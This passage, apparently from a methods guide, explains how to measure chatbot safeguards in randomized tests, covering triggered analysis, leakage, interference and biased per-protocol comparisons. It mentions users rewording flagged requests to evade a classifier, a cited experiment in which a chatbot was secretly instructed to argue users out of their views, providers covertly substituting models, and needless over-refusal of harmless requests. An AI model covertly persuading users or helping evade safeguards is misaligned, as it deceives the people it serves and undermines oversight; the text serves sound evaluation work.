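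The losses at each step multiply. Suppose one family in ten links its accounts, an alert is sent in one in five of the dangerous conversations in those families, and an alert prevents harm half the time. Offering alerts to every family would prevent harm in only 1% of dangerous conversations. A trial that randomized the offer would need a very large sample to detect this effect, and a null result would be almost no evidence about how well alerts work when they are sent.

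### Triggered analysis and silent logging

Much of the random error in a diluted comparison comes from units that the safeguard can't affect. An evaluator can reduce this error by removing those units, but must remove the same kinds from both conditions. In the assigned condition, the log records which requests made the classifier fire. In the comparison condition, the evaluator can get the same information by running the classifier *silently*, so that it records a verdict on every request but doesn't change the reply. The evaluator then compares only the flagged requests from the two conditions. Companies that run online experiments call this *triggered analysis*.

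In the invented example, silent logging would mark 6,000 requests in each condition. These requests drew 250 harmful replies in the assigned condition (4.2%) and 1,050 in the comparison condition (17.5%), a difference of −13.3 percentage points. Multiplying this difference by the 60% of requests that trigger the safeguard gives −8 points, which equals the effect of assignment.

The triggered effect of −13.3 is smaller than the complier effect of −16 because it includes the 1,000 always-takers in each condition. If the evaluator can identify and drop them as well, the harm rates become 4% and 20%, and the difference is −16. *Zero to Hero*, a paper from Airbnb (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), treats the triggered effect and the complier effect as identical, which is correct in the experiments it addresses because nobody in the comparison condition can get the treatment.

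Triggered analysis arrives at the same −8 points with more precision. In the example, the variance of the estimate is about 2.6 times lower, which is the same improvement as collecting 2.6 times as many requests. The gain grows as triggering becomes rarer. Deng and colleagues give the rule of thumb that variance falls by a factor of one over the trigger rate, so a 5% trigger rate cuts it about 20-fold. The reasoning has two steps:

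- The comparison uses only 5% of the units, which makes the variance of the triggered effect 20 times higher.
- Multiplying that effect by 0.05, to convert it to an effect on everyone, divides its variance by 400.

The net reduction is 20-fold. In the paper's simulation with a 5% trigger rate, the standard error fell from 0.0122 to 0.0032, cutting the variance roughly 15-fold.

The rule assumes that outcomes vary about as much among the untouched units as among the touched ones. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, distinguish measures to which only triggered users can contribute, such as profile views in a test of the profile page. Everyone else has a value of zero on these measures and adds little noise. If harmful replies in a safeguard test came only from requests on which the classifier would fire, dropping all the other requests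 would reduce the variance by at most about 15% at the harm rates above. Silent logging helps most when many harmful replies come from requests that the classifier misses.

Working out what the other condition would have done also takes computing time. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, describe experiments at Amazon where this could mean computing the alternative display for billions of visits a day. They computed it for only a random sample of visits and still reduced the standard error by 36% in a real experiment. Scoring a request with a small classifier takes fairly little computing. For a system prompt or a fine-tune, the evaluator would have to generate a second full reply. Because a chatbot's wording varies from one run to the next, a different reply wouldn't prove that the safeguard had acted.

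Silent logging is impossible for a protection that people have to choose, because nobody knows which families in the comparison condition would have linked their accounts. Deng and colleagues propose a substitute. People who are offered the option and decline it should be unaffected by the offer. The researchers therefore give more weight to comparison users who resemble these decliners, then measure the difference in outcome between the decliners and the reweighted comparison group. If the weights are right, that difference is only noise, and subtracting a suitable multiple of it from the main estimate makes the estimate more precise.

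They tried this on an experiment with 2.5 million users, in which 5% of those offered a new feature activated it. Weights based on users' earlier behaviour reduced the variance 125-fold, but a difference that should have been zero apart from noise clearly was not (p = 10⁻³⁴). After they added two measures of activity during the experiment, the method passed this test, and the variance was still 59 times lower than in the simple comparison. However, passing a test is weaker evidence if the analyst kept adding variables until it passed than if it passed at the first attempt.

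### When the safeguard changes who triggers

Triggered analysis compares like with like only under two assumptions, which Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020) state for experiments at Facebook in *Network experimentation at scale*. Whether a unit triggers must not depend on its own assignment or any other unit's, and the outcome of a unit that doesn't trigger must not depend on those assignments either.

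Chatbot users can easily break both assumptions. When the classifier flags a request, the user may reword it until the classifier no longer fires. The reworded request isn't in the triggered set, so if it draws a harmful reply, the analysis omits it and the classifier looks better than it is. Another user may give up after one refusal, so the assigned condition lacks flagged requests that the comparison condition contains.

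Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, show how large such a change can be. On Twitter, a classifier scored replies from both treatment and control users before they were posted. Treatment users who were about to send an offensive reply saw a message asking them to reconsider, and could then send, edit or delete it. Control users saw no message. The groups were almost equal in size (109,501 and 109,551 users), but the treatment group wrote 212,848 replies that qualified for the message and the control group wrote 226,095. The message had changed what people wrote later, so comparing flagged replies one by one would have compared different sets of replies.

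Katsaros and colleagues avoided this by comparing users. They randomly assigned each user when that user first wrote a qualifying reply, before the message could have influenced anything. They then counted all the offensive replies the user sent during the experiment. The treatment group averaged 5.80 and the control group 6.20, a reduction of 6.4%. An evaluator of a chatbot safeguard could likewise include each user from their first flagged request and grade everything that follows, flagged or not.

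Faulty logging can cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues report that about 10% of triggered experiments at LinkedIn used to be biased. In one, the site stopped showing a promotion to members who had clicked on it or had seen it more than twice, and the code also stopped logging them. Only the treatment group could see the promotion, so that group's most active members disappeared from the data. A test of a safeguard that suspends users after several flagged requests would have the same flaw if the log omitted suspended users.

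LinkedIn's basic check compares the number of triggered units in each condition with the number the random split should produce. A mismatch too large for chance means that something has changed which units trigger. Matching numbers are less conclusive, because a safeguard could drive away some users and attract others. Karrer and colleagues add a check on units that did not trigger but belong to a group in which another unit did. For a chatbot, the group could be all of one user's requests. If users with at least one flagged request get more harmful replies to their *unflagged* requests in the assigned condition, they may be rewording what the classifier caught.

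### A chatbot that argued only when the topic came up

A recent persuasion experiment measured both the dilution and the undiluted effect. It tested a potentially harmful instruction instead of a safeguard, but the instruction worked like many safety rules in a system prompt. Every assigned user's chatbot had it, and it took effect only when a certain subject came up.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used the same service without those instructions. After eight weeks, assignment to the instructed chatbot had moved opinion by 0.034 standard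 deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069.

The researchers had expected nearly every assigned user to encounter a mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave users in all conditions an economics news story and suggested topics for conversation, which brought the share to 60% by the end. Some of those mentions didn't include an argument for the intended side. Assignment raised the share of users who had at least one conversation with such an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives a complier effect of about 0.07 standard deviations.

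Dilution explains only part of the small effect. Some users in the comparison condition had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end of the study, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. If hidden persuasion had been just as powerful whenever it reached someone, the effect of assignment would have been about 0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18, five times what the researchers found. Dilution therefore halved the effect, and something else reduced it by a further factor of five. One possible cause is a weaker message, since the sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words per hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

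Timing may also matter, since Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden conversations had taken place weeks earlier. To look into this, they used classifiers to find openings for UBI in every condition, much as in a triggered analysis. Among people who had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect of assignment was 0.099 standard deviations, and with a seven-day window it was 0.059. They warn against reading these figures as causal, because the groups depend on what people did after assignment. The number of conversations with openings was the same with and without the instruction, about 18 per person, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the same kinds of people had them.

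The researchers also had a cleaner measure, which assignment couldn't affect because it was based on earlier conversations. They replayed each person's conversations from before the assignment with the persuasive instruction added, and recorded how often the chatbot raised UBI. The third of users with the highest scores went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but the researchers found no sign that the instruction shifted opinion more in the highest third. This is weak evidence that extra exposure does nothing, because if opinion shifted in proportion to the number of persuasive conversations, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, and the trial was too small to detect that.

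The figure of 0.034 is the relevant one for predicting what would happen if a company quietly gave its chatbot this instruction. It may be too high, because the researchers paid people to use the service and added features to create openings for the instruction to apply.

### Is the effect of assignment conservative?

Researchers often describe the effect of assignment as conservative, meaning that it lies between zero and the effect of the treatment. If so, a safeguard that passes the test must be at least as effective as the result suggests. Murray and colleagues accept this for trials in which the comparison group gets a placebo and nobody knows who is in which group. In those trials, assignment to a drug that does nothing also does nothing, and if some patients don't take a drug that works, the effect of assignment shrinks towards zero.

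Safeguard tests rarely meet those conditions, because assignment can change users' behavior by itself. A classifier that delays every reply by two seconds may make users ask fewer questions, including harmful ones, even if it blocks nothing. A notice that the company screens conversations may do the same. Suppose that in the invented example such a notice deters some users with disguised requests, and the never-takers' harm rate falls from 30% to 25%. Never-takers make up 40% of requests, so the effect of assignment grows from −8 to −10 points. This is the right figure for deciding whether to launch the classifier together with the notice, but it overstates the effect of the classifier alone. Dividing it by the 50-point difference in application rates would give −20 instead of the true −16. A triggered analysis would leave out the notice's contribution, because it discards the requests on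 which the classifier doesn't fire.

The claim also fails when a test compares two safeguards. Suppose one filter cuts harmful replies by 20 points where it acts but reaches only 30% of requests, and another cuts them by 10 points and reaches 80%. Assigning the first filter cuts harmful replies by 6 points overall and assigning the second cuts them by 8, so the second comes out ahead even though it is weaker where it acts. A developer who has to choose today should take the second, but the result would mislead one who could extend the first filter's reach.

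Even when the effect of assignment is a conservative estimate, it is a poor guide to harm because it understates the risk. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Women's Health Initiative's trial of hormone therapy after menopause in the United States. Women assigned to the hormones developed breast cancer at a rate 25% higher than women assigned to a placebo, but by the sixth year only 58% of the hormone group were still taking their pills. The estimated increase for women who kept to the treatment was 68%. That second estimate depends on adjusting correctly for the reasons why women stopped, but a patient who intends to take the pills every day needs it, because the 25% figure would lead her to underestimate her risk.

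Partial coverage dilutes a safeguard's drawbacks in the same way. In the persuasion experiment, assigned users rated the chatbot as more biased by only 0.12 standard deviations, an average that includes the 40% who had never seen it mention UBI. Dilution can also make a cheap safeguard seem as good as an expensive one. If the two differ on only a quarter of requests, and the cheap one lets through 6 points more harm on those, the overall gap is 1.5 points, and a developer who tolerates a gap of 2 points will declare them equivalent.

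With over-refusal, the error can reverse a decision. Suppose the classifier in the example also fires on 2% of harmless requests, and the cautious model refuses 40% of these where the ordinary model would refuse 5%. The refusal rate for all harmless requests rises by only 0.7 points, which looks small next to an 8-point fall in harmful replies. But for the people affected, who might be nurses asking about overdoses, a refusal is eight times as likely. The two averages also cover different requests, since the 0.7 points apply to harmless requests and the 8 points to risky ones. If one request in a thousand is risky, then in a million requests the classifier prevents about 80 harmful replies and causes about 7,000 needless refusals.

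## Safeguards that leak into the comparison condition

The 8-point effect in the invented example comes from a comparison condition that already had some protection. The copy of the classifier in a customer's app acted on 1,000 of the 10,000 comparison requests, and only 50 of those drew harmful replies. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 (25%) would have drawn harmful replies without the classifier. The comparison condition would then have had 2,450 harmful replies instead of 2,250 if no classifier had acted in it, a rate of 24.5%. The assigned condition's rate would still be 14.5%, so the effect of assignment would be −10 points instead of −8.

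Both numbers are correct. The −8 is the *added effect* of the evaluator's classifier on top of whatever else is running, and it is the right figure if the app will keep its copy. A developer who plans to launch a new product with no other filter needs the −10. It is an error to report 8 points as the effect "compared with no safeguard".

The test can't measure the 25%, because all 1,000 of those requests were filtered. If the filter never turns a harmless reply into a harmful one, their unfiltered harm rate could be anything from 5% to 100%, which puts the clean effect between −8 and −17.5 points. A side test of 300 of the app's requests, with the copy switched off, would estimate their harm rate to within about 5 points. Because the leak affected only one request in ten, that would add only half a point of uncertainty to the clean effect.

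Leakage also makes the effect harder to detect. A clean test would need about 240 requests per condition for an 80% chance of a significant result, and the leaky one needs about 370. The next table shows heavier leaks, assuming that each covers a random share of the requests on which the classifier can fire:

| Share of catchable requests already filtered in the comparison condition | Effect of assignment | Requests needed per condition |
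|---|---|---|
| None | −10 points | About 240 |
| 25% | −7.5 points | About 410 |
| 50% | −5 points | About 880 |
| 75% | −2.5 points | About 3,300 |
| 90% | −1 point | About 20,000 |

The last row describes two safeguards that do nearly the same job. Either one will seem to reduce harmful replies by only one point if the evaluator tests it while the other is running. A developer who thought these results showed what each safeguard does alone might remove both, and harmful replies would rise by about 10 points.

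### Filters beneath an "undefended" model

When an evaluator uses a model through a provider's API, the provider may run its own filters, which stay on even when the evaluator's classifier is switched off. Zhang and colleagues therefore used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for their experiments on what a guard reads, so that no provider's filter could explain the results. They also tested hosted models. To allow for filtering by the provider, they counted every empty reply from these models as a refusal. This keeps the count of harmful replies correct, but if a provider's filter emptied a reply in the "no defence" condition, that condition still included a safeguard.

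Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves know which filters are applied to it, but they aren't testing the hosted product. A company that builds on a hosted model will have the provider's filter in place anyway, so the useful estimate for that company is how much the safeguard adds to the filter, as long as the provider leaves the filter unchanged.

### Requests that go to a different model

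A provider can also change which model replies. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2 September 2025) announced that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. By 28 September the company was testing this, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). Turley wrote that the system routes each message separately, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. OpenAI disclosed the router, but The Decoder reported that the switch becomes obvious only to users who ask.

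An evaluator that autumn might have tried to measure how much better GPT-5-thinking handled users in distress than the older GPT-4o did by typing the same messages into ChatGPT with each model selected. The router could have sent the GPT-4o messages to the safer model as well. Messages showing acute distress, which mattered most to the comparison, would have been the most likely to be rerouted, so a spot check with everyday messages, such as questions about cooking, would have found nothing wrong. Asking ChatGPT which model is active is also an imperfect check, because the question is a new message and the router may handle it differently from the one before.

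Misrouting can also be accidental. In August 2025 a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of Anthropic's own account, reports that a later change in how the company balanced traffic made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025). Anthropic blamed only bugs and, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes, denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

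This bug shows that a provider may not serve the configuration an evaluator requested, although it neither added a safeguard nor swapped in another model. It also shows how much the size of a leak depends on whether it is measured by request or by user. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted request. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong servers, later requests from the same user tended to go there too. In a test that assigned users to conditions, a minority would have had much of their traffic affected and the majority would have had none affected.

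Some providers may substitute models on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a company that sells access to a named model could covertly serve another to save money or because the requested one is overloaded. The replacement might be a version fine-tuned on different data, which could refuse more or fewer harmful requests than the model named in the evaluator's results. A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and serve the advertised model only for those.

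*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a way to detect a provider that swaps in a different model for only a fraction of its replies, which cannot be detected from any single reply. The method measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the claimed model, and checks whether too many are unusually surprising. Honest providers complicate this because they run the same model with different settings, so the evaluation's 143,955 responses included some from 26 honest services. Other tests, once adjusted to accept the same legitimate settings, had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. Calculating the surprise requires a copy of the claimed model, so outsiders can audit sellers of open-weight models this way but not makers of closed ones.

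A random 10% substitution would change the invented test's result only slightly. Even if the substitute's replies in the comparison condition were as safe as those in the assigned condition, a 10-point effect would shrink only to 9. A router that selects the requests under study is a much greater threat to the estimate, although it may divert a far smaller share of all traffic.

### What an untreated model has already learned

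When the safeguard is a fine-tune, the comparison condition is a second model without that training. Researchers cannot confirm from logs that this model is free of the safeguard's influence. Web text now contains many chatbot conversations, including refusals, and developers sometimes train one model on another's replies. A model trained on such data may refuse to explain how to make a bomb even without safety training.

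A hypothetical model would give harmful replies to 60% of a set of requests if its training data contained no refusals, 40% with ordinary data, and 10% with ordinary data followed by a safety fine-tune. A test of the fine-tune would measure a reduction of 30 points. That is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to fine-tune this model, but it understates the total effect of safety training, because many of the refusals in the ordinary data that lowered the rate from 60% to 40% were produced by earlier models' safety training.

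In the main example, the customer's app protected some requests completely and left the others alone, so an evaluator who identified the app's requests could exclude them. Refusals in training data change the weights that produce every reply, so no request is unaffected. The label "always-taker" also fits badly, since each request receives a little of the safeguard rather than all or none of it. To get a clean comparison, the developer would have to train another model on data with the refusals filtered out, which is expensive, and the filter would miss some. Measuring how often the comparison model refuses costs less and shows whether the model has learned to refuse, but it doesn't identify where the model learned to do so.

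### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

On a live platform, the comparison condition can change while a trial is running. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes a trial that academics led by Andrew Guess ran with Meta on about 23,000 consenting users of Facebook and 21,000 of Instagram. They gave a random group a feed in reverse chronological order, while the comparison group kept the usual ranking algorithms. The chronological feed showed people more political and untrustworthy content and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it didn't significantly change their polarization or other political attitudes.

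The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the presidential election on 3 November, Meta made 63 emergency ("break-glass") changes to Facebook's algorithmic feed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. This introduced a safeguard against misinformation into the comparison condition partway through the trial. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticised the original paper for not reporting these changes.

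Guess and his co-authors found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between the election and early March 2021. They concluded that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

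A rough calculation suggests how large that portion could be. Of the trial's 91 days, 51 came after the election. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% fall and did not affect the chronological feed, and if users viewed about the same amount each day, the usual algorithm would still have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%.

The assumptions are shaky, however. The 24% comes from comparing periods, not randomly assigned groups, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the fall. The two teams also measured different things, with Bagchi and colleagues counting links to news outlets with poor ratings for factual accuracy and the original study counting all posts from accounts with two or more reports against them. Some emergency measures may also have affected the chronological feed, since stopping people from re-sharing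 a false story leaves less of it for any feed to show.

Later research makes it more plausible that the measures had a large effect. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion posts that US adults had re-shared at least once. The spread of misinformation fell sharply when Facebook moderated most aggressively. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that misinformation was unlikely to have fallen to near zero by itself just before an election. He also said that Facebook had made too many changes for anyone to tell which of them mattered.

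The original authors replied that their results compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, as Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports. They stood by their conclusions and noted that their paper had acknowledged that changes to the algorithm could affect the interpretation. They are right about what the trial estimated, because random assignment makes the difference between the two feeds a sound estimate for those three months, whatever the algorithm contained. But their paper also concluded that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarization, and most readers would take that as a statement about the algorithms that run in ordinary times. The critique succeeds against that broader reading on exposure to untrustworthy content. Bagchi and colleagues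 had data only on what people viewed, so whether the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes remains unknown.

Accounts differ on how much the academics knew about the measures. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about them. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. González-Bailón and colleagues, who include Guess, write that the academic co-authors asked Meta for more details and didn't get them. The exact dates would have let analysts estimate the effect separately before and after each change. The trial's researchers had registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm because it knows researchers are watching.

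Chatbots also change in this way while researchers are studying them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an update to ChatGPT's default model that cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80%, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 practitioners described their experience of running trials with AI. One had begun to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" while still designing a study, and could no longer get the earlier version.

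Paskov and colleagues distinguish updates that reach all participants together from those that give different participants different versions at the same time. An update that reaches both conditions equally doesn't bias the comparison, but it changes what the trial estimates. If an update halved the harm rates in both conditions of the clean invented test, the effect would shrink from −10 to −5 points that day. A trial with half its requests on each side of the update would estimate −7.5 points, which is not the effect under either version of the model. As one remedy, the practitioners suggested that the developer guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of the study.

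### Control participants who use AI anyway

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with practitioners, all of them *human uplift studies*, which measure how much an AI system helps people perform a task. Fifteen randomly gave some participants access to a language model and compared them with a control group. Seven of the 16 looked at worst-case misuse, such as whether a model could help an attacker. The treatment in these studies is access to AI instead of a safeguard, but a leak still shrinks the estimated effect, and the consequence is worse. If control participants secretly use a chatbot, the model under test looks less helpful to attackers and therefore safer than it is.

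Suppose 30% of people can complete a dangerous task with the model and 10% can without it. If a quarter of the control group use an equally capable model, their success rate rises to 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. The trial would then need about 120 participants in each group, instead of 60, to detect the smaller difference. The median study in the interviews had 110 participants in total, so a leak of this size could easily produce a null result even when the danger is real.

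One practitioner expects cheating to be "much more salient in LLM uplift studies" than in drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug, especially when the uplift study's control group is allowed to use the internet. This is an informed expectation, not a measured rate. How much people cheat also depends on what they stand to gain. Rewards for success make a trial more realistic, since real attackers want to succeed, but they also give control participants a reason to open a chatbot.

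The practitioners suggested several ways to reduce the problem:

- lending participants restricted laptops, or blocking AI sites on the network
- monitoring the control group's use of AI
- offering an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty

They also suggested removing people who broke the rules. That can create a new bias, because participants who turn to a chatbot may be those who were struggling, and the control group would look more capable without them. It is more useful to keep everyone in the analysis and treat the admissions as a record of who used a chatbot.

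A stricter ban isn't always better. One practitioner pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so the effect of an assistant is always relative to the tools people already use. If researchers want to know what a new model adds when everybody already has last year's chatbots, the control group should have those chatbots too. The leak then becomes part of the design, and the researchers know what each participant was using.

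### When one user's treatment changes another's outcome

Leakage differs from *interference*, in which treating one unit changes the outcome of another even if no safeguard acts on the second. A user whose request the classifier blocks might find a wording that gets past it and post that wording on a forum. If a comparison user then tries it on a model with no classifier, the harm rate in the comparison condition may change. The classifier's logs would not show the connection, because the classifier never processed the comparison user's request.

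Leakage of an effective safeguard shrinks the effect of assignment, but interference can shrink or inflate it. Karrer and colleagues give an example of inflation from a Facebook experiment that gave more prominence to job advertisements with few applications. When the researchers randomized individual users, applications to jobs with no previous applicants rose by 71.8%. Part of this increase arose because the treatment lowered the control group's figure. Once a treated user had applied for a job, an application from a control user no longer counted as the first, even if that person would have applied anyway. When the researchers randomized whole commuting zones, so that people competing for the same jobs were mostly in the same condition, the increase was 49.7%.

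In the other experiment, Facebook hid most emoji replies to users' stories (short-lived posts) behind a single icon. Viewers sent about 24% fewer emoji replies whether the researchers randomized individuals or clusters of people who interacted often. The effect on the people who posted the stories was visible only with clusters, where they received 6.4% fewer emoji replies. Under individual assignment, people who posted stories in either condition got replies from both treated and untreated viewers, so the two groups' experiences hardly differed.

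Randomizing whole groups instead of individuals makes estimates less precise. In the jobs experiment, the margin of error was 5.1 points when individual users were randomized and 17.8 when commuting zones were. Making up that difference through sample size alone would take about 12 times as much data. Karrer and colleagues expect many product changes to cause too little interference to justify this loss of precision. By default, their system randomizes some people individually and others in clusters within the same experiment. If the two estimates agree, the more precise individual one is probably good enough. To test a chatbot safeguard in the same way, an evaluator could assign some companies as a whole and randomize individual employees in others. Researchers running trials with human participants can keep the treatment and comparison groups apart by scheduling them at different times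 or recruiting from scattered places.

When users mix too freely for any grouping to work, an evaluator can assign time periods to conditions instead. A coin flip decides whether the safeguard is on or off for all users during each hour or day. Frequent switching also spreads gradual changes in the model over both conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that results could drift by up to 10 points between data collected at different times, which is as large as the clean effect in the invented example. A week with the safeguard off followed by a week with it on could therefore produce a 10-point "effect" from drift alone.

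This design is weak because effects can outlast the period that caused them. A trick that users discover while the safeguard is off still works, or at least still circulates, after the safeguard comes back on. Attitudes can persist too. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports on an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right, and the shift remained after people went back to a chronological feed. Evaluators can discard the data just after each switch or lengthen the periods, but longer periods leave fewer to compare. A four-week test that switches at most once a day has at most 28 periods to compare, even if it handles millions of requests.

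## Comparing only the cases where the safeguard was applied

A reduction of 8 points may disappoint a developer whose classifier never fired on 40% of the requests assigned to it. One tempting response is to leave those requests out, and evaluators do this in two ways. An *as-treated comparison* sorts requests by whether the classifier fired and ignores the condition they came from. A *per-protocol comparison* keeps only the requests that went as planned, which are the assigned requests on which the classifier fired and the comparison requests on which it didn't. In the invented example, these are the harmful replies:

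| Comparison | Classifier fired | Classifier did not fire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-treated | 300 of 7,000 (4.3%) | 3,400 of 13,000 (26.2%) | −21.9 points |
| Per-protocol | 250 of 6,000 (4.2%) | 2,200 of 9,000 (24.4%) | −20.3 points |

The true effect on compliers is −16 points, so the as-treated comparison overstates it by 37% and the per-protocol comparison by 27%. A larger test would narrow the per-protocol estimate's 95% confidence interval, which is already about −21.3 to −19.3, without correcting the bias.

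### Where the extra points come from

Most of the error comes from the never-takers, the disguised requests that the classifier misses. They draw harmful replies 30% of the time, compared with 20% for compliers without the classifier. The per-protocol comparison drops all 4,000 never-takers from the assigned condition, where the classifier can be seen not to fire on them, but keeps the 4,000 in the comparison condition, where they can't be told apart from compliers. There they raise the harm rate from 20% to 24.4%, which adds 4.4 points to the apparent effect. The always-takers in the assigned condition offset only 0.2 points of this.

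The as-treated comparison moves the assigned never-takers to the unprotected side instead of dropping them. That side then has 8,000 never-takers and 5,000 compliers, and the error grows.

Both methods can show a benefit when there is none. Suppose the "cautious" model behaves exactly like the ordinary one, so firing changes nothing, and the always-takers get harmful replies 25% of the time. Both conditions then have a harm rate of 24.5%, and the estimated effect of assignment is zero, which is correct. The per-protocol comparison still shows a highly statistically significant reduction of 3.6 points.

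Real guards can produce much larger errors. These are the counts from the experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which the guard WildGuard protected the model InternVL3:

| Requests | Harmful replies, no defence | Blocked by WildGuard | Harmful replies with WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in plain text | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 encoded as computer code | 57 | 28 | 48 |
| All 200 | 62 | 128 | 48 |

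On the pooled requests, WildGuard reduced harmful replies by 14, or about 11 per 100 requests it blocked. A per-protocol comparison puts the reduction at 31 per 100, because it compares the 128 blocked requests, none of which drew a harmful reply, with the 200 undefended ones, of which 31% did. Even if the true reduction were 8 points larger, the most that such reductions varied between runs, it would be only 17 per 100. The per-protocol estimate is too high because WildGuard mostly blocked plain requests, which this model nearly always handled safely without it.

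The per-protocol comparison can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is. If the classifier in the invented example missed mainly mild requests, and never-takers drew harmful replies only 10% of the time, the comparison would give −11.4 points.

### "How well it works when it works"

People who defend these comparisons usually say that they want to know how well the safeguard works when it works. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

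1. The developer wants to know how much the classifier reduces harm on the requests it acts on.
2. Assigned requests on which it didn't fire say nothing about that reduction, so the evaluator should drop them.
3. Comparison requests on which no classifier fired show what would have happened to the remaining assigned requests without it.

The developer's aim is reasonable. Murray and colleagues defend a similar aim in medicine, using the example of a cancer-prevention trial in which about 30% of the people invited to a screening colonoscopy declined. The effect of the invitation is hard to apply elsewhere, because the number and kind of people who decline vary from place to place. The effect of having the colonoscopy is closer to what a patient wants to know.

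They call this second quantity the per-protocol *effect*, and they stress that an effect is different from the method used to estimate it. The two are easy to confuse here because they share a name. Researchers can set out to estimate the per-protocol effect and still get it wrong by using the simple per-protocol comparison.

The argument fails at step 3. The coin flip made the full 10,000 assigned requests comparable with the full 10,000 comparison requests. But the classifier selected the 6,000 requests, while the 9,000 include the kind it would have missed, so the coin flip does not make these two smaller groups comparable.

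Step 2 is right that the missed requests don't show what the safeguard would have done if it had fired, but they do show that never-takers draw harmful replies 30% of the time. An evaluator needs that figure to work out how many of the comparison condition's harmful replies came from never-takers and correct the comparison accordingly. Dropping the missed requests discards the figure, which the instrumental-variable estimate in effect uses.

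### When adjustment can rescue the comparison

According to Murray and colleagues, a valid estimate of the per-protocol effect generally requires clearly defining adherence to the protocol, collecting data on the factors that predict both adherence and the outcome, and adjusting for them.

Whether a case followed the protocol depends on what the protocol allows. In CHARM, a trial of the heart drug candesartan, the protocol allowed patients to stop the drug if they developed abnormal kidney function or low blood pressure, so a patient who stopped for either reason was still following it. Similarly, if a developer's design lets a request through whenever the classifier takes longer than two seconds, a request that times out was handled as designed, and excluding it from the comparison would test a different product.

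To see how adjustment works, leave out the customer's app, whose requests the evaluator can identify in both conditions. Suppose a reviewer who doesn't know the assignments labels every other request as plain or disguised:

| Requests | Assigned, classifier fired | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 160 of 4,000 (4%) | 832 of 5,200 (16%) | −12 points |
| Disguised | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 1,368 of 3,800 (36%) | −32 points |
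| All, without adjustment | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 2,200 of 9,000 (24.4%) | −20.4 points |

The classifier fired on four plain requests for every disguised one. Averaging the first two differences with the same four-to-one weighting gives the correct answer, −16 points.

This relies on the assumption that, without the classifier, the requests in each row that it would catch and those it would miss are equally likely to draw a harmful reply. Statisticians call this assumption *principal ignorability*. It fails if the label is too coarse. "Disguised" covers both clumsy and clever disguises, and a clever one may get past both the classifier and the model. Suppose disguised requests draw harmful replies 24% of the time if the classifier would catch them and 35% if it would miss them, while all plain requests draw them 19% of the time. The totals stay the same, but the adjusted estimate becomes −17.6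 points, so adjustment removes most of the error but not all of it.

A randomized test can check the assumption. If it holds, the disguised requests that the classifier missed in the assigned condition should be harmful at the same rate as all disguised requests in the comparison condition. In the second version the rates differ, at 35% and 32%. This check assumes that the switch affects replies only through the classifier. An evaluator who accepts that can get −16 from an instrumental-variable estimate without labelling anything. Adjustment is therefore most useful when nobody randomized the safeguard, or when switching it on may change replies in other ways. Where possible, silent logging is better than both adjustment and the instrumental-variable estimate.

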